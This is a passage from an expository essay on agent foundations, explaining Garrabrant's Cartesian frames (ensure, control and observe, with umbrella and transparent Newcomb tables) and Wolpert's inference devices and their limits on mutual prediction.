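Hobson's rule can be written as a table with a row for each S, a column for each h and the surviving histories as entries. Scott Garrabrant developed a more general theory of such tables before he developed finite factored sets. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns one possible world to each pair of options. The worlds can be complete histories, and the table itself has no time order.

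*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that the agent need not be an object that persists over time, and that inputs, outputs and time are to be derived from the table. A frame is one way of dividing the world into agent and environment, and the same set of worlds has many frames. Swapping the rows and columns gives another frame, in which the agent and environment exchange roles.

Garrabrant's example is an agent that may carry an umbrella. Each entry in the table is a world.

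| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A property of the world, such as "the agent has an umbrella", is a set of worlds. Three definitions replace outputs and inputs:

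- **Ensure:** the agent can ensure a property if every world in some row has it.
- **Control:** the agent controls a property if every world in some row has it and every world in some other row lacks it.
- **Observe:** the agent can observe a property if, for any two options, there is an option that gives the same world as the first wherever the result has the property, and the same world as the second wherever it doesn't.

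With only the first two rows, the agent controls whether it has an umbrella but cannot observe the rain, because none of its options depend on the weather. With all four rows, it can observe the rain and also controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, which the theory treats as no less basic than controlling whether it carries the umbrella. The agent observes the rain in the sense that it has the options of an agent that knows the weather, and the model includes no particular moment at which it looks at the sky.

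Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the agent controls nothing. It can still ensure that either it has an umbrella or a meteor strikes. It can also observe the meteor, by the definition, because all its options give the same result in that column. Hobson's rule requires a value for histories without the agent, while a frame can list them among the worlds.

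### Why nothing can be both seen and controlled

Garrabrant proved that an agent can't both observe and control the same property, provided the table has at least one column. Suppose it could. In any column, some option a gives a world with the property and some option b gives a world without it. Because the agent can observe the property, it also has an option that copies b where the property holds and a where it doesn't. In that column, this option would produce a world without the property if the property held, and a world with it if it didn't. No world can meet this condition, just as no history is consistent with the reversing loop in Life.

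An all-powerful agent therefore observes nothing of interest, while a bystander with only one option observes everything. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this is counterintuitive. In a theory of choices, the closest thing to an input is something the agent can make its choices depend on. Everything trivially meets this condition for the bystander, because it has no choices to vary.

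The usual version of transparent Newcomb makes a good test of these definitions. With a perfect predictor there is one column, and the four policies give these worlds:

| Policy | World |
|---|---|
| Always take one box | full, one box |
| One if full, both if empty | full, one box |
| Always take both | empty, two boxes |
| Both if full, one if empty | empty, one box |

The agent controls whether the box is full, so by the theorem it cannot observe whether the box is full, even though it is looking into it. This agrees with the updateless theories, in which the contents depend on the agent's policy. The first two policies also give the same world, since what the agent would do with an empty box is irrelevant if it never sees one. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats options with identical rows as the same act from the agent's point of view.

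The version with the stricter predictor doesn't form a frame, because one policy has two worlds and another has none. A frame must have exactly one world for each pair of options, much as Baumeler and Wolf require exactly one consistent history for each choice of operations. Hobson's rule is more general in this respect, but only because it doesn't specify utilities for the other cases.

Frames also don't provide a causal direction in a reversible automaton. In the XOR world, suppose an agent can set cell 0 at step 0 to 0 or 1, and every other cell at that step is 0. If the frame's environment also includes the slice at step −1, all zeros, the agent controls cell 1 at step 1 but has no effect on it at step −1. If the environment includes the slice at step 1 instead, the agent controls cell 1 at step −1 but has no effect on it at step 1. Both frames describe lawful histories, and the direction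 comes from which slice one assigns to the environment.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a way to represent one agent at different times. An agent that commits to an option has fewer options afterwards, so the later agent is a "subagent" of the earlier one. This orders the two agents by their options, but calling the one with more options earlier assumes that agents lose options as time passes, and in the reversed history the agent would gain them.

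Cartesian frames also don't recommend actions. They describe what an agent could do and leave utilities and probabilities to be added later. They assume that the agent can freely choose among its options, an assumption that is hard to justify in a deterministic grid.

### Devices that answer questions

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines prediction and observation in the same timeless way, using functions on the set of all world histories that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of these functions. The setup X(u) is how someone has configured the device in history u, including the question put to it, and the conclusion Y(u) is its answer, yes or no.

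A device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity might have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does it have this value?" in every history with that setup. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a minimal example with three histories:

| History | Setup | Answer | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
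| b | 2 | no | 1 |
| c | 1 | no | 2 |

Setup 1 correctly answers "is the quantity 1?", since the answer is yes in history a and no in history c. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where it correctly answers no to "is the quantity 2?". The device therefore infers the quantity.

The definition doesn't specify when the setup, the answer or the quantity occurs. The same limits therefore apply whether the device predicts a quantity that comes after its answer, or observes or remembers one that comes before. For example, no device can infer its own answer, because no setup can guarantee a correct reply to "is your answer no?". This remains true even if the device has unlimited computing power, or if someone has given it the correct answer in advance.

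Wolpert's proof that two devices cannot infer each other requires them to be distinguishable, meaning that every setup of one occurs together with every setup of the other in some history. If two such devices could infer each other, Alice would have a setup that always gives the same answer as Bob, and Bob would have one that always gives the opposite answer to Alice. Some history would contain both setups, and there Alice's and Bob's answers would have to be both the same and different.

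Without the condition on setups, two devices can infer each other. Suppose a single switch sets both devices, so that their answers always match in one switch position and always differ in the other. Each device then infers the other, because the two conflicting setups never occur together. Wolpert also defines strong inference, in which one device can infer the other's answer while forcing it into any chosen setup. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable.

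These limits are hard to escape because the definition of inference is so undemanding. As Wolpert notes, a right answer counts even if the device reached it by accident. A stricter definition would make mutual inference even harder.

Wolpert's theorem also applies to the predictor that was a problem for Hobson's rule. We can treat the agent's policy as its setup and taking one box as "yes". An agent that can adopt either of the last two policies can make its choice match the box's contents or oppose them, so it infers the prediction in Wolpert's sense. If the predictor can likewise be set to fill the box exactly when the agent takes one box, or exactly when the agent takes both, then the predictor infers the choice. The theorem then implies that some policy and some setting of the predictor never occur together in any history. For example, an agent cannot have the policy of taking both boxes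 only when the second is full if the predictor is set to fill that box exactly when the agent takes one.

In a world with a causal order, an agent that sees the box before choosing can make the prediction wrong, so the predictor fails. Wolpert's theorem doesn't assume a causal order, and it doesn't determine whether the agent or the predictor has to fail.
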